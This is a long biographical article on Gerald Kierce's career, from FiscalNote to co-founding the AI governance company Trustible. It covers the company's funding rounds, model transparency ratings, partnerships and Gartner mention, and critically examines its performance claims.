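# Gerald Kierce: career from FiscalNote to Trustible

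## Education and years at FiscalNote, to 2022

Gerald Kierce (also Gerald Kierce-Iturrioz) is a technology executive from Puerto Rico and the chief executive of Trustible, which sells software for overseeing an organisation's use of artificial intelligence. He founded the company with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, an engineer and former colleague, and runs it from Arlington, Virginia. *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025) profiled the company for the county's economic development office. Before Trustible, Kierce spent more than eight years at FiscalNote, a Washington company whose software tracks legislation and regulation for law firms, corporate legal departments and governments.

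Kierce's move from FiscalNote to Trustible is the main reason to look at his career. FiscalNote sold AI for keeping up with the law, while Trustible sells a way to keep AI compliant with the law and with a company's own rules. In its launch announcement, Trustible (2023) said that its founders had been "applying AI to the policy landscape" and would now apply policy to AI. The public record is thinnest for the FiscalNote years, and most of what is available comes from Kierce himself, his employers, or speaker biographies published by event and podcast hosts.

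### AI governance, in brief

AI governance means the rules, reviews and records by which an organisation decides which AI it may use, for what, and under whose responsibility. Organisations usually make these decisions separately for each use case, which is one particular application of an AI system. Suppose a bank licenses a language model. Its customer service team wants the model to draft replies to complaints, which a clerk will read before sending. Its personnel department wants the same model to rank job applicants. The ranking is much riskier, because a biased one denies people jobs and may get the bank sued, while a clerk can fix a clumsy draft in a minute. Under a working governance programme, someone at the bank records both uses, names a person responsible for each, and decides what tests the ranking tool must pass before anybody relies on it.

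The EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework come up constantly in this line of work. The Act is a European Union law that sets duties according to the risk of how an AI system is used. If the bank recruits in Europe, using AI to rank applicants counts as high-risk and brings obligations on data quality, record-keeping and human supervision, while using it to draft replies for a clerk brings far lighter ones. The NIST framework, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, and regulators don't fine banks for ignoring it.

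For most of Kierce's time at FiscalNote, companies had little AI-specific regulation to comply with. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

### From San Juan to Washington

The fullest account of Kierce's early life is a 2026 conference biography, AI Data & Analytics Network's *Gerald Kierce*. According to this biography, he is "originally from Puerto Rico" and graduated from the University of Dayton, a Catholic university in Ohio, with degrees in entrepreneurship and political science. A shorter version, attached to The Tesoro AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Responsible Innovation* (2024), places him more specifically in San Juan, which is at least his home town and may be his birthplace. The university lists him with the class of 2013.

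Before FiscalNote, Kierce worked in the communications office of the Meridian International Center, a Washington non-profit that works in public diplomacy. He also worked in the professional services practice of the Corporate Executive Board, which sold research and advice to corporate managers and is now part of Gartner. The biography doesn't date either job or describe the work, but it runs backwards from the present, so Meridian probably came first. Both jobs must have been short or overlapped with his studies, because he seems to have joined FiscalNote about a year after graduating.

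Kierce came to AI through politics and business rather than a technical education. He does not appear to claim one; the published outline of the Tesoro episode includes a segment on "navigating AI without a technical background".

### What FiscalNote sold

FiscalNote was about a year old when Kierce joined. FiscalNote's *Our Company* says its founders had worked in government and found that information about laws and regulations was scattered and hard to interpret. The founders, Tim Hwang, Gerald Yao and Jonathan Chen, left Maryland for Silicon Valley in June 2013, ran the project from a Motel 6 for a few months, and returned east with investors' money. A company text on the recruitment site Hired names the backers as Mark Cuban, Jerry Yang and the venture firm New Enterprise Associates. Kierce, who shares a first name with Yao, was an early employee and had no part in starting the company.

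Stanford Law School's *FiscalNote*, an entry in a directory of legal technology companies, describes the product as a platform for analysing legal, regulatory and policy data with AI. Suppose an Ohio legislator introduces a bill to limit how long shops may keep records of what their customers buy. A retail chain with stores in thirty states employs a lawyer to track such bills. Without software, she has to check thirty legislative websites, each with its own layout, and a keyword search for "privacy" could miss the bill because it may never use the word.

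A service like FiscalNote's first copies the bill from the legislature's site, along with its sponsors, committee and current status, and stores everything in the same format as bills from elsewhere. It then uses natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to identify the bill's subjects. A model trained on thousands of bills that people labeled by subject compares the new wording with the old and tags the Ohio bill "consumer data" and "retail". The lawyer follows those tags, so she gets an alert, and another when the committee amends the text. If the bill passes, a state agency may have to write detailed regulations under it, and the software can track those drafts in the same way. With a large store of past bills, a model can also estimate a bill's chances from how earlier ones with similar sponsors and committees fared.

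Documented parts of FiscalNote's system fit this outline. BBB National Programs' *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, a speaker's biography of Trustible's other founder, credits him with helping to build FiscalNote's systems for taking in data, its search infrastructure and a shared machine learning platform. The lawyer can't learn from any of these whether the bill is worth fighting. FiscalNote writes that it learned early that technology alone was not enough, and it came to sell human analysis alongside the software.

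### Growth, up to the stock market

FiscalNote was small when Kierce joined. Its head of operations arrived in autumn 2013, when it had fewer than ten employees. FiscalNote's *Mike Stubbs*, an undated staff profile, gives a later count of 450 full-time staff, with offices from Baton Rouge to Seoul. In 2018 the company bought CQ Roll Call, a publisher of news about the US Congress, from the Economist Group. The World Economic Forum's *Timothy Hwang* reports almost 5,000 clients and more than $230 million in venture capital and acquisition financing. A large part of FiscalNote's funding came late. Fortune reported it in December 2020, in *FiscalNote raises 160 million to help companies track government legislation*.

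By the spring of 2022 FiscalNote was close to a stock market listing, which Kierce, writing for his old university, expected to be on the NASDAQ. The company listed instead on the New York Stock Exchange, in August 2022 according to The Tesoro AI Podcast, and its later announcements carry the ticker symbol "NYSE: NOTE". FiscalNote reported annual recurring revenue, roughly the yearly value of its current subscriptions, of $103 million at the end of June 2022, 16% more than a year earlier. Kierce was a vice president by then, but his division's share of that revenue is not public.

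### Kierce's roles

According to his biographies, Kierce was vice president and general manager of FiscalNote's AI Solutions division, served as chief of staff, and worked in corporate development, product marketing, and customer success. The conference and podcast biographies are worded almost identically, so they count as one source, presumably Kierce or Trustible.

The list seems to give his posts in chronological order from the bottom up. Customer success means helping subscribers get enough out of a product that they renew. Product marketing means working out who should buy it and how to explain it to them. A chief of staff works directly for the chief executive on whatever most needs doing. Corporate development usually covers acquisitions and partnerships, and a general manager is responsible for the results of a whole line of business. The sequence is plausible for someone who joined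 a start-up in his early twenties, but it is an inference from the order of the list, because neither biography dates any of the posts.

Chief of staff is the only one of Kierce's FiscalNote jobs with a known length. In the University of Dayton's *Inspiring the 10 Under 10* (2022), which asked young alumni who had most influenced them, Kierce chose Hwang and said he had spent two years as Hwang's chief of staff during "a transformational period" for the company. He did not say which two years, and the phrase could equally describe the CQ Roll Call purchase or the approach to the listing. The piece is a warm tribute to a man who was still his boss, and it covers Hwang's achievements more than Kierce's. As a contemporary source, it confirms that Kierce was a vice president and general manager in early 2022, though only the later biographies name his division.

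That division is the part of his FiscalNote career most relevant to what he did next, but no available source lists its products, customers or staff, or the date he took it over. His title probably meant real commercial responsibility. When FiscalNote (2023) appointed a general manager for a different division, Geopolitical & Market Intelligence, it put him in charge of three products: FrontierView, Oxford Analytica and Predata. Kierce's job may have been similar.

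AI Solutions may have sold one of two FiscalNote products. The first is Anvil, the platform of Forge, an AI company founded in 2017 that FiscalNote bought in 2021. According to FiscalNote's announcement of the purchase, Anvil turned outside information about companies, industries and world events into data that banks, asset managers and hedge funds could feed into their own risk models. The second is a suite called "Alternative Data, AI, and ESG Solutions", which FiscalNote was marketing around the time of its listing. "Alternative data" means information that investors use beyond company accounts and market prices, and ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. The names overlap and the dates roughly fit, but nothing on record ties Forge or the suite to Kierce, so crediting him with either would be a guess.

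The gap matters for judging his later claims to expertise. Running a business that sells AI products teaches a person what customers ask about them and what makes a sale stall. Deciding which AI tools to allow inside a bank or hospital is different work, and there is no public record of Kierce doing it before Trustible.

The University of Dayton named Kierce to its first "10 Under 10" class of young alumni in 2022. In *I Lead by Choosing Love*, written at the time, the university's president, Spina, said that Kierce sat on the board of Proyecto 85, a group that works to get more women elected in Puerto Rico, and was its only male member.

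### How long he stayed

Kierce seems to have started at FiscalNote around the middle of 2014. No source states this date, but in the Dayton tribute, from about March 2022, he wrote that he had worked at the company for "nearly eight years". That fits the "8+ years" he gave in an interview better than the "nearly a decade" in both biographies.

The end of Kierce's time at FiscalNote is more certain. Trustible announced its launch on 19 April 2023 and described both founders as former FiscalNote employees. Even if Kierce had left the day before, he would have been there a little under nine years, so "8+ years" is more accurate than "nearly a decade", which is a generous rounding. The launch announcement also applied "nearly a decade" to Gamino-Cheong, for whom it is less accurate, since BBB National Programs lists seven and a half years at FiscalNote. The description of Kierce as an early employee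 is better supported, because a start in mid-2014 would put him there within about a year of the company's beginnings in a Motel 6.

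## Founding Trustible and finding first backers, 2023 to 2024

### Applying policy to AI

FiscalNote's software could alert a bank's lawyer that the European Union had proposed a law on AI. The lawyer still had to work out which of the bank's AI systems the law would cover, what it would require for each, and who at the bank would do the work. Kierce and Gamino-Cheong built Trustible around these tasks. Its AI governance platform keeps an organisation's reviews and records of its AI in one place and automates parts of them.

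The founders were betting that companies would have to build AI more carefully. In a mission text on Founder Lodge, a site that tracks start-up funding, Trustible predicted that AI development would move away from "moving fast and breaking things" and come to resemble the making of medical devices, where manufacturers track and reduce possible harms. That requires a lot of record-keeping, and Trustible offered the workflows, documentation tools and reports. The bet depended heavily on regulators, and neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework was binding when the company launched.

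Trustible cited a survey by the consultancy Accenture as evidence of demand. It found that 77% of the enterprises surveyed had made future AI regulation a company-wide priority, but only 6% had built the capability to govern AI responsibly. More than 80% intended to spend at least 10% of their AI budgets on meeting regulatory requirements by 2024. These figures show concern about regulation more than demand for Trustible's product, since companies may spend that money on lawyers instead of software.

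In the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), published eleven months after the launch, Kierce said he had spoken to hundreds of companies about their AI strategy. He thought most had good intentions but lacked the tools or skills to foresee a biased system and prevent the harm. In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large American health systems, he said organisations might have hundreds or even thousands of use cases, while a hospital system might have only a handful of people to review them.

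In the same interview, Gamino-Cheong said the platform helps customers build an AI inventory, a list of their AI use cases, models and suppliers, with the person responsible for each. Customers who need this help presumably don't know all the AI they are running or who is responsible for it. But the interview is weak evidence of what the founders had heard from customers before they started the company, because by 2026 they had spent three years selling a product to address these problems.

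### How the founders divide the work

Gamino-Cheong brought the engineering experience. According to BBB National Programs, he spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote, where he worked as a software engineer, technical lead and engineering director. He describes himself as a machine learning engineer and is a non-resident affiliate of Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute.

Kierce's background was commercial. According to his Founder Lodge biography, in his last job at FiscalNote he led commercial strategy and business operations for a portfolio of AI products and helped identify and assess companies that FiscalNote might buy.

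Gamino-Cheong is Trustible's chief technology officer. Kierce told the Responsible AI Institute in 2024 that he divided his job into product development, customer engagement and "market education", which means explaining to possible buyers why they need AI governance. Two years later, Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that he oversaw product development. Kierce may have handed that part over, or he may help decide what customers need while Gamino-Cheong manages how it is built, a common arrangement in software companies with one technical founder.

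### The launch and the first $1.6 million

Trustible launched publicly, or came "out of stealth", on 19 April 2023. The same day, it announced a $1.6 million pre-seed round, one of a young company's first sales of shares to outside investors. Trustible called the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it had set out to raise.

Harlem Capital led the round, and VamosVentures, another venture firm, also took part. Jarrid Tingle and Henri Pierre-Jacques founded Harlem Capital in 2015. Carta, whose software the firm uses, describes it as one of the largest venture firms focused on diversity. Harlem Capital says it aims to invest in 1,000 diverse companies over 20 years. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Trustible on the deal, gives the same figure for the size of the round, as does a headline in Harlem Capital's *Reports & News*.

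The rest came from angel investors, including Tim Hwang and Gerald Yao, the FiscalNote founders for whom Kierce and Gamino-Cheong had worked. Kierce had been Hwang's chief of staff, so Hwang knew what he was backing better than any outside investor did. The investment may also have been partly a favour to a former colleague. The amount each angel invested is not public.

Several of the other angel investors had worked in government, and investors who know regulators are useful to a company whose sales depend on regulation. Julius Genachowski had chaired the Federal Communications Commission before joining the investment firm Carlyle, Neal Parikh had been New York City's director of AI, and Joe Zhao of Millennia Capital had worked at the Federal Reserve. Jim Hunt of Lavrock Ventures came from corporate technology and had been chief executive of Ernst & Young Technologies.

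Trustible planned to spend the money on hiring, growth and developing its product, which was meant to help customers follow the NIST framework and comply with the AI Act. It was already working with pilot customers in technology, financial services and healthcare, but named only one, the text-analysis company Citibeats. Ivan Caballero, Citibeats' chief executive, said he wanted to prepare for the AI Act before it took effect. He predicted that Trustible "will play a crucial role", but the announcement included no pilot results.

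The company also announced that it had joined the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit founded in 2016 that offers its members AI assessments, benchmarks and certifications. Other members included Amazon Web Services and Boston Consulting Group. Membership is not a certification, and the institute did not mention any test of Trustible's software when it welcomed the company.

Trustible is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. Its careers page described this as a legal commitment to a "double bottom line" of financial performance and responsibility to society. The legal form fits what the company sells, but it leaves directors much room to decide how much weight to give the public benefit.

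Six months after the launch, The First 100 (2023), a podcast about how founders find their first customers, put the money raised at "over $1.8m", from Harlem Capital, VamosVentures and angels. No source explains why this is about $200,000 higher than the earlier total. When Trustible (2025) announced its seed round, it listed JHH VC among its existing investors. The launch announcement had not named this firm, so it may have invested later, or it could equally have been one of the unnamed backers of the first round.

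### Google's award

Trustible next received funding from Google, without selling any shares. *Introducing the 2024 Google for Startups Founders Funds recipients* (Kulycky, 25 June 2024) named Trustible as one of 20 American start-ups that would each receive $150,000 in cash, $100,000 in Google Cloud credits, and mentoring from Google staff. The programme supported Black and Latino founders using AI. Google for Startups' *Latino Founders Fund* lists Kierce among the alumni of the programme's Latino branch.

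Google took no equity in return, so the founders and earlier investors kept the whole company. If Trustible had instead raised the $150,000 by selling shares at a valuation of, say, $6 million including the new money, the buyer would have owned 2.5% of the company and had a claim on the proceeds if Trustible were sold. The credits were worth less than their face value because Trustible could spend them only with Google.

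In ARLnow's *Arlington-Based Startup Trustible Receives Google Investment* (2024), a press release, Kierce said the support would go into developing the platform. Google's cash came to a little under a tenth of what the pre-seed round had raised, which was useful for a small company but would not have paid for many engineers.

### Rating models by what their developers disclose

Two months before the award, on 23 April 2024, Trustible (2024) published its Model Transparency Ratings, which graded 21 large language models on how much their developers disclosed about them. Kierce had told the Responsible AI Institute a month earlier that when Trustible chose a model for its own products, it compared performance, cost and risk, and that risk was the hardest to judge because developers disclosed so little about it. So Trustible decided to compare their disclosures and offer the results to customers.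 It put the ratings on a public website and built them into its platform, so they also served as advertising.

Trustible's AI and policy teams did the work, and Trustible published the method. The teams drew up 30 criteria from research on how to document AI and from the final text of the AI Act, mainly its articles and annexes on general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. They picked the most widely used language models, including those available through the large cloud providers, and grouped close variants into "families" because variants released together usually shared the same documents.

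For each family, the teams read only what the developer had published on its website, in press releases and technical papers, and on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The ratings reflect those documents as they stood between late February and mid-March 2024. Some criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer had posted an acceptable use policy. For others, such as disclosure of training data sources, the teams graded transparency as unknown, low, medium or high. "Medium" generally meant that a company considering the model could tell from the documents whether it suited the task. "High" meant that the documents gave more detail than the Act or established good practice required. The teams noted the source and a short reason for each grade.

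Trustible sorted the criteria into three weighted groups, covering the model, its data and its evaluation. The overall rating depended on these weights and on how many criteria earned a "yes" or at least a "medium". The evaluation group applied only to the largest models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" and subjects to extra duties. The EU had not yet designated any, so Trustible made its own list of these models.

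OpenAI's GPT-4 was on that list. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built the model or what data it had used, and GPT-4 received the lowest grade for data transparency. But OpenAI had published a long "system card" describing the model's evaluations and safety tests, which counted in its favour in the evaluation category.

Trustible concluded that most of the 21 families would not have met the Act's transparency requirements, which were then expected to take effect in mid-2025. Every model with freely downloadable weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) scored at least "medium" overall. Mistral-Large, from the French company Mistral, received the lowest overall score, although Mistral's earlier models had been highly transparent. Only two families, OLMo and Aya, came with a full public dataset and a clear account of how the developers had prepared it.

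Trustible acknowledged that the grades involved judgement, and its view that "medium" would satisfy the Act had no legal force. It has also had a possible conflict of interest since June 2024, because it grades Google's models and has received money from Google. Google's Gemini 1.5 was among the models with the lowest data grade that April. Nothing on record suggests that the money changed a rating.

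Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies rather than models, also found, as Trustible had, that developers with open weights disclosed more than closed ones. The link was weaker than in Trustible's ratings, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released open weights and still scored in the bottom half. Disclosure about training data has remained weak. Trustible described a second version of its ratings in *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?* in April 2025. It covered 39 models, nearly a quarter of which scored 10% or less on data. Overall scores ran from 25% for xAI's Grok 2 and 3 to 80% for the OLMo models.

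In August 2026, the EU began enforcing its rule that developers publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability, reported that month in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most of the summaries it had graded earned about a C for transparency.

These scores rate developers' transparency, not how their models behave. Trustible compared its ratings to credit ratings, but a credit rating is a forecast that a borrower will repay, which can be checked against later defaults, and a transparency rating makes no such forecast. A thoroughly documented model may still invent facts or treat some groups of people unfairly, and a secretive developer's model may do well on both counts. Trustible also relied on the developers' documents without checking whether they were true.

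Testing the models directly can produce quite different results. In October 2024 the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI, working with two research institutes, released a tool that tests models in categories drawn from the AI Act, such as technical robustness and safety, and scores them from 0 to 1. According to The Star's *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or more, though the tests also exposed weaknesses in some models. Six months earlier, all three companies had models in Trustible's lowest grade for data transparency. The two exercises may not have covered the same model versions, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

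Disclosure is still useful before testing starts. A hospital that learns a model's training data contained no medical literature, or nothing in its patients' language, can drop the model. If the documents look fine, the hospital still has to try the model on its own cases.

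## Funding, partnerships and Kierce's present role, 2025 to 2026

### The $4.6 million seed round

On 10 June 2025, a year after Google's award, Trustible announced a seed round of $4.6 million, nearly three times the size of its pre-seed round. The lead investor was Lookout Ventures, a Washington firm that backs young business-software companies outside Silicon Valley. Tau Ventures, Inner Loop Capital, Alumni Ventures and FoundersX joined, and the earlier backers Harlem Capital, VamosVentures and JHH VC invested again.

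The best-known investor on the list was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who took part through his private office. He said that Trustible "uniquely addresses this critical need", a claim that is hard to reconcile with Kierce's own count, a year later, of more than 100 competing vendors. The other individuals named were Larry Quinlan, a former chief information officer of Deloitte; Mike Gamson, who had run the legal software company Relativity; and Adrian Fenty, a former mayor of Washington. Trustible did not publish how much each investor put in.

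Kierce said the money would go toward expanding the team, improving the product and adding customers with global operations. Bedford reported a plan to double the Arlington team. Nobody has published the headcount from before or after the funding, so it is hard to check whether that happened. *Trustible Responsible AI Governance*, a product listing with user reviews from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, put the staff at 11 to 50 in March 2026, a range too wide to show whether the team doubled.

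The two announced rounds total $6.2 million, excluding Google's award. Funding databases give other totals. VCBacked's *Trustible* lists $4.6 million, which leaves out the first round. Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for Trustible raising $2M in April 2023* (2023) lists $7 million, probably because it rounded each amount up to the nearest million. Wilson Sonsini, which advised Trustible on both deals, gives the same amounts as the company, so $6.2 million is the best figure.

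### One use case, from proposal to audit record

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool that records doctor-patient conversations and drafts the medical notes. The clinic manager requesting it first fills out an intake form on Trustible's platform, describing what the tool would do, whose data it would use and which supplier makes it. Her answers become an entry in the hospital's AI inventory. The platform can also use AI to review the supplier's documents, so hospital staff don't have to read them all.

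The platform then scores the risk based on attributes of the use case and uses the score to recommend next steps, according to Gartner's listing. Using a tool to take notes in a consultation should score well above using it to record a staff meeting, because a consultation involves health data and a mistake in the notes could lead to the wrong treatment. A hospital might approve the staff meeting use with a quick sign-off and send the consultation use to a committee with a full impact assessment.

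The next step is to identify individual risks. The OECD's *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes software that identifies risks for each use case and suggests ways to reduce them. For the note-taking tool, these might include stolen recordings, invented symptoms and doctors who stop reading the drafts. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that organisations often already have protections, especially for privacy and security, but don't recognise them. Once they match protections to risks, he said, twenty apparent problems may shrink to two or three. For example, the hospital's existing encryption may deal with the stolen recordings, so the committee can concentrate on the invented symptoms.

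The committee might approve the tool on condition that a doctor checks every note. Kierce told CHAI that this works only if the hospital trains people to spot errors and overrule the system. The platform records the decision, who made it and the evidence they had, and matches these records to more than ten sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Simplify, a job-search site, lists a feature from July 2026 called AI Controls that maps a single safeguard to several sets of rules. The hospital would then document the doctor's check once instead of separately for each set.

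Trustible continues to update its risk assessments after an AI tool is approved, as new research, regulatory guidance and reports of AI failures appear. The supplier may also replace the model behind the tool. Gamino-Cheong said developers often disclose little about what has changed, so customers have to assess the new version themselves.

An auditor could learn from this that the hospital reviewed the tool carefully, but not whether it recognizes spoken drug names correctly, unless the hospital had tested that and added the results. Trustible's software can connect to the tools developers use to build and run models, according to the OECD entry, but the company focuses on the decision to deploy. Gamino-Cheong said in June 2026 that the governance challenge "isn't about monitoring models in production".

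Trustible sells the platform by annual subscription. The Standard tier has ready-made workflows, while Enterprise adds the full library of frameworks, custom features and connections to a customer's other software. Both tiers allow unlimited use cases, models and suppliers, which is sensible for an inventory because a fee per entry would give customers a reason to leave things out.

### Partnerships

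In 2025 Bedford listed Google, Microsoft, a Georgetown University research centre and a NIST consortium among Trustible's collaborators, but did not describe the work. Five other partnerships are better documented.

On 28 August 2025, Carahsoft (2025), a large reseller of technology to the public sector, announced that it would distribute Trustible's platform to US government agencies through its resellers. Setting up a new contract with a start-up can take an agency months, so it is often easier to order through one that a distributor already holds. The arrangement gives Trustible access to buyers but no particular advantage with them. Carahsoft had signed a distribution deal with Truyo, a competitor, three months earlier. In January 2026 it became a distributor for another competitor, as reported in TechIntelPro's *Credo AI Partners with Carahsoft to Bring AI Governance to Government* (2026).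 The customers Trustible named that summer did not include a government agency, though the list was incomplete.

The partnership with Armilla AI, announced on 8 October 2025, pairs Trustible's reviews with insurance. Armilla is a Canadian managing general agent, a firm that arranges and sells policies for the insurers who carry the risk. Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI* lists the risks Armilla covers, including errors by algorithms, generative AI "hallucinations" and model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world changes from what its training data described. If the hospital's tool invented an allergy and the patient sued, such a policy might pay some of the cost. The two products suit each other because an insurer pricing the policy would want to see much of what the hospital keeps in Trustible. The number of customers who have bought both is not public.

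In January 2026 Trustible became the lead sponsor of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems (Trustible, 2026). The sponsorship provides money and a research partner for the non-profit behind the database, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and incident data for Trustible's platform. A report on the platform that an AI tool invented a diagnosis at one hospital, for example, could prompt another hospital to recheck its own tool. Anyone can download the database, but sponsors also get early and guaranteed access to the data, opportunities for joint branding, and "direct input into the development of the database". That input could create a conflict of interest, because Trustible's customers use AI systems that could end up in the collection. The arrangement is a one-year trial.

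Leidos and Trustible (2026) announced the most ambitious of the partnerships on 4 February 2026. Leidos is a defence and technology contractor with 47,000 employees and annual revenue of about $16.7 billion. It contributes experience of building AI agents for government customers. These are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Such agents would do parts of a review on the platform Trustible provides.

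The companies had tried a small part of this in a proof of concept. Leidos used Trustible's platform for intake, the first stage of its reviews, and cut the time from weeks to hours, or in some cases minutes, depending on the system's complexity and risk. The companies did not publish how many systems the test covered, how they measured the old process, or whether the faster one missed anything. The more advanced agents were still under development, and the companies said only that these might shorten reviews further. They hoped to serve civilian, defence and intelligence agencies but named none that had signed up.

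Later descriptions have overstated the result. Simplify credits the two companies with cutting "defense governance approvals" from weeks to hours, but the trial covered only intake, and a proposal that clears intake in an hour can still wait a month for a committee. Leidos adopted the platform for its internal governance, which is better evidence that it found the software useful. This makes Leidos a customer as well as a partner, so its praise is not neutral.

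Trustible was working with the Coalition for Health AI by March 2026. Kierce said that customers had pointed him to the coalition by asking whether he had seen its frameworks. The coalition writes guidance for hospitals, and Trustible builds it into software because, Kierce said, his company "can't be experts in every industry". More than 150 people from over 100 healthcare organisations wrote the coalition's governance playbooks, which HIT Consultant describes as a baseline for the coalition's software partners. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, is also drawing on the playbooks for a voluntary certification it is preparing. Credo AI has joined the coalition's partner programme too.

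### Customers and performance claims

Trustible has never published how many customers it has. In its seed announcement, it said that 38% of its customers came from the Fortune 500, 62% were publicly traded and "over 87%" had global operations. Eight is the smallest number of customers that fits these percentages, with three in the Fortune 500, five publicly traded and seven operating globally, but 16 or 24 would fit equally well. By the summer of 2026, Trustible was naming eight customers "and others", including Leidos, the insurer Guardian Life, the brewer Molson Coors and the investigations firm Kroll.

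On 22 July 2026, Trustible (2026) said that customers using its platform approve four times more use cases, move through intake ten times faster and cut governance cycle times by 60%, with all of their use cases "audit-ready". Trustible (2026) had published the same figures on 17 June, at one point attributing them to reports from customers. Neither announcement includes a baseline, a sample or a method, so a reader can't tell whether the figures are averages or the best cases, how many customers they come from, or what period they cover.

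The missing baseline matters most for the fourfold increase. A company that approved five use cases in 2024 and twenty in 2026 may also have had four times as many proposals, since most large companies were adopting AI quickly in those years. Some of the growth would have happened even if the company had tracked its use cases in a spreadsheet. To measure the platform's effect, Trustible would need to compare its customers with similar companies that did not buy it, or at least report the share of proposals approved before and after customers started using it.

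The two speed claims can both be true. If a review used to take 30 days and intake accounted for 20 of them, making intake ten times faster would save 18 days, or 60%. If intake took only five days, the same speedup would save four and a half days, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from later stages. Trustible has not published how long each stage takes.

Even accurate figures would measure throughput rather than safety, because a committee that approved everything without scrutiny would also approve more use cases in less time. A more useful measure would be how often approved systems later caused harm or had to be withdrawn, compared with those approved under the old process. Trustible did not cite any outside audit that a customer had passed to support the term "audit-ready".

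The closest thing to independent testimony about Trustible is a set of five reviews on Gartner's site, all with five stars and all posted between 6 and 10 April 2026. The timing suggests that Trustible asked customers to write them, as software companies often do. Several reviewers praise the company's staff at least as warmly as the software, and one describes weekly sessions with a dedicated account manager. The criticisms are mild. One user found that the many customisation options took time to learn, and another wanted easier navigation and more detail on the financial return from each use case. A manager at a finance company said the platform helped identify risks more efficiently, and a security director said it sped up reviews, but neither gave a figure.

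### Gartner's first Magic Quadrant

Both announcements with performance figures were mainly about a mention in Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, published on 16 June 2026. A Magic Quadrant is a report that compares the suppliers in a market and plots them on a chart, and large companies often use it to decide whom to invite to bid. As OneTrust describes the chart, one axis shows a vendor's "completeness of vision" and the other its "ability to execute". Vendors that do well on both are Leaders, and these included ServiceNow, Truyo and IBM, which had the highest position. OneTrust was a Visionary, strong on vision but weaker on execution, and Holistic AI was a Challenger, strong on execution but weaker on vision.

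Trustible received an honorable mention but isn't on the chart. Gartner generally gives these mentions to vendors that don't meet its criteria for inclusion but may still interest buyers. The criteria often involve revenue or customer numbers, which a company of Trustible's size could easily miss, but Trustible has not explained why it was left off. If the companion report covered only the vendors on the chart, Trustible didn't get a score there either. Holistic AI says Gartner scored 13 vendors in that report. In a market of more than 100 vendors, a mention is a mild distinction, and it indicates that Gartner's analysts had looked at the product, but not that they preferred it to others.

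Trustible toned down its account of the Gartner listing between June and July. It changed "Recognized" to "Mentioned" in the headline, and "validates" to "reflects" in Kierce's statement that the listing "validates what our customers already know". It also dropped a long quotation from Gartner that described what the platform does without rating it. Gartner restricts how vendors may use its research, which may explain the changes.

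A Gartner market forecast also disappeared. Gartner expected spending on AI governance platforms to grow 67.5% a year, from $65 million in 2024 to more than $1.4 billion by 2030. Split equally among 100 vendors, the 2024 spending would have given each $650,000, less than it costs to employ a handful of engineers. If the forecast is right, the market will have room for several sizeable companies by 2030, but many of the 100 will have to sell up or close before then.

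A buyer choosing between a start-up and an established vendor therefore has to consider, in part, whether the start-up will survive. A bank may need its approval records years from now, and IBM is more likely than Trustible to still be in business to supply them. ServiceNow and Microsoft can also add AI governance to software the bank already uses, which Simplify lists among the main threats to Trustible. A specialist can offer closer attention and a product built for this one task, as the reviewers found. Gartner advises buyers in its standard notice not to select "only those vendors with the highest ratings", so Trustible's position outside the chart is not in itself a reason to rule it out. Before signing, a cautious customer could try the platform on a few real use cases and check that its records can be exported.

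### Kierce's job now

Kierce is still chief executive, and much of his documented work is public-facing. The 2025 seed announcement listed a marketing director as the press contact, while the three announcements from February, June and July 2026 list Kierce himself. He was scheduled to speak at a responsible AI conference on 24 June 2026 with Sophia Toomey, who manages AI governance at the contractor Leidos, about how the company had built its programme and what AI agents would change. According to his AI Data & Analytics Network biography, he also advises, invests in or sits on the boards of various start-ups and non-profits, including the Northern Virginia Tech Council, a regional business association.

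Trustible, which Kierce runs, remains a public benefit corporation and said so in both of its summer 2026 announcements. The performance figures in those announcements all concern speed, volume or paperwork, and none measures public benefit.

The announcement of 22 July appears to be Trustible's latest major news as of early December 2026. There is no sign of a new funding round, a sale of the company or a change of chief executive since then.

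## What Kierce argues about governing AI

Between 2024 and 2026, Kierce's public case for AI governance shifted from why a company should do it to how. In March 2024 he gave the Responsible AI Institute three reasons: it is good business, regulation will require it, and "It's the right thing to do!" Speaking to CHAI on 18 March 2026, he said little about revenue or particular laws and much more about reviewing hundreds of use cases, training staff and weighing benefits against harms. The questions partly explain the change, because the institute asked why organisations must prioritise governance, while CHAI asked for advice on implementing it. Kierce sells AI governance software, so all of these arguments also help to sell it.

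### Whether governance pays

Kierce based his first reason on "a recent Gartner report". He said that 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had seen costs fall. He did not name the report, and it is uncertain which one he meant.

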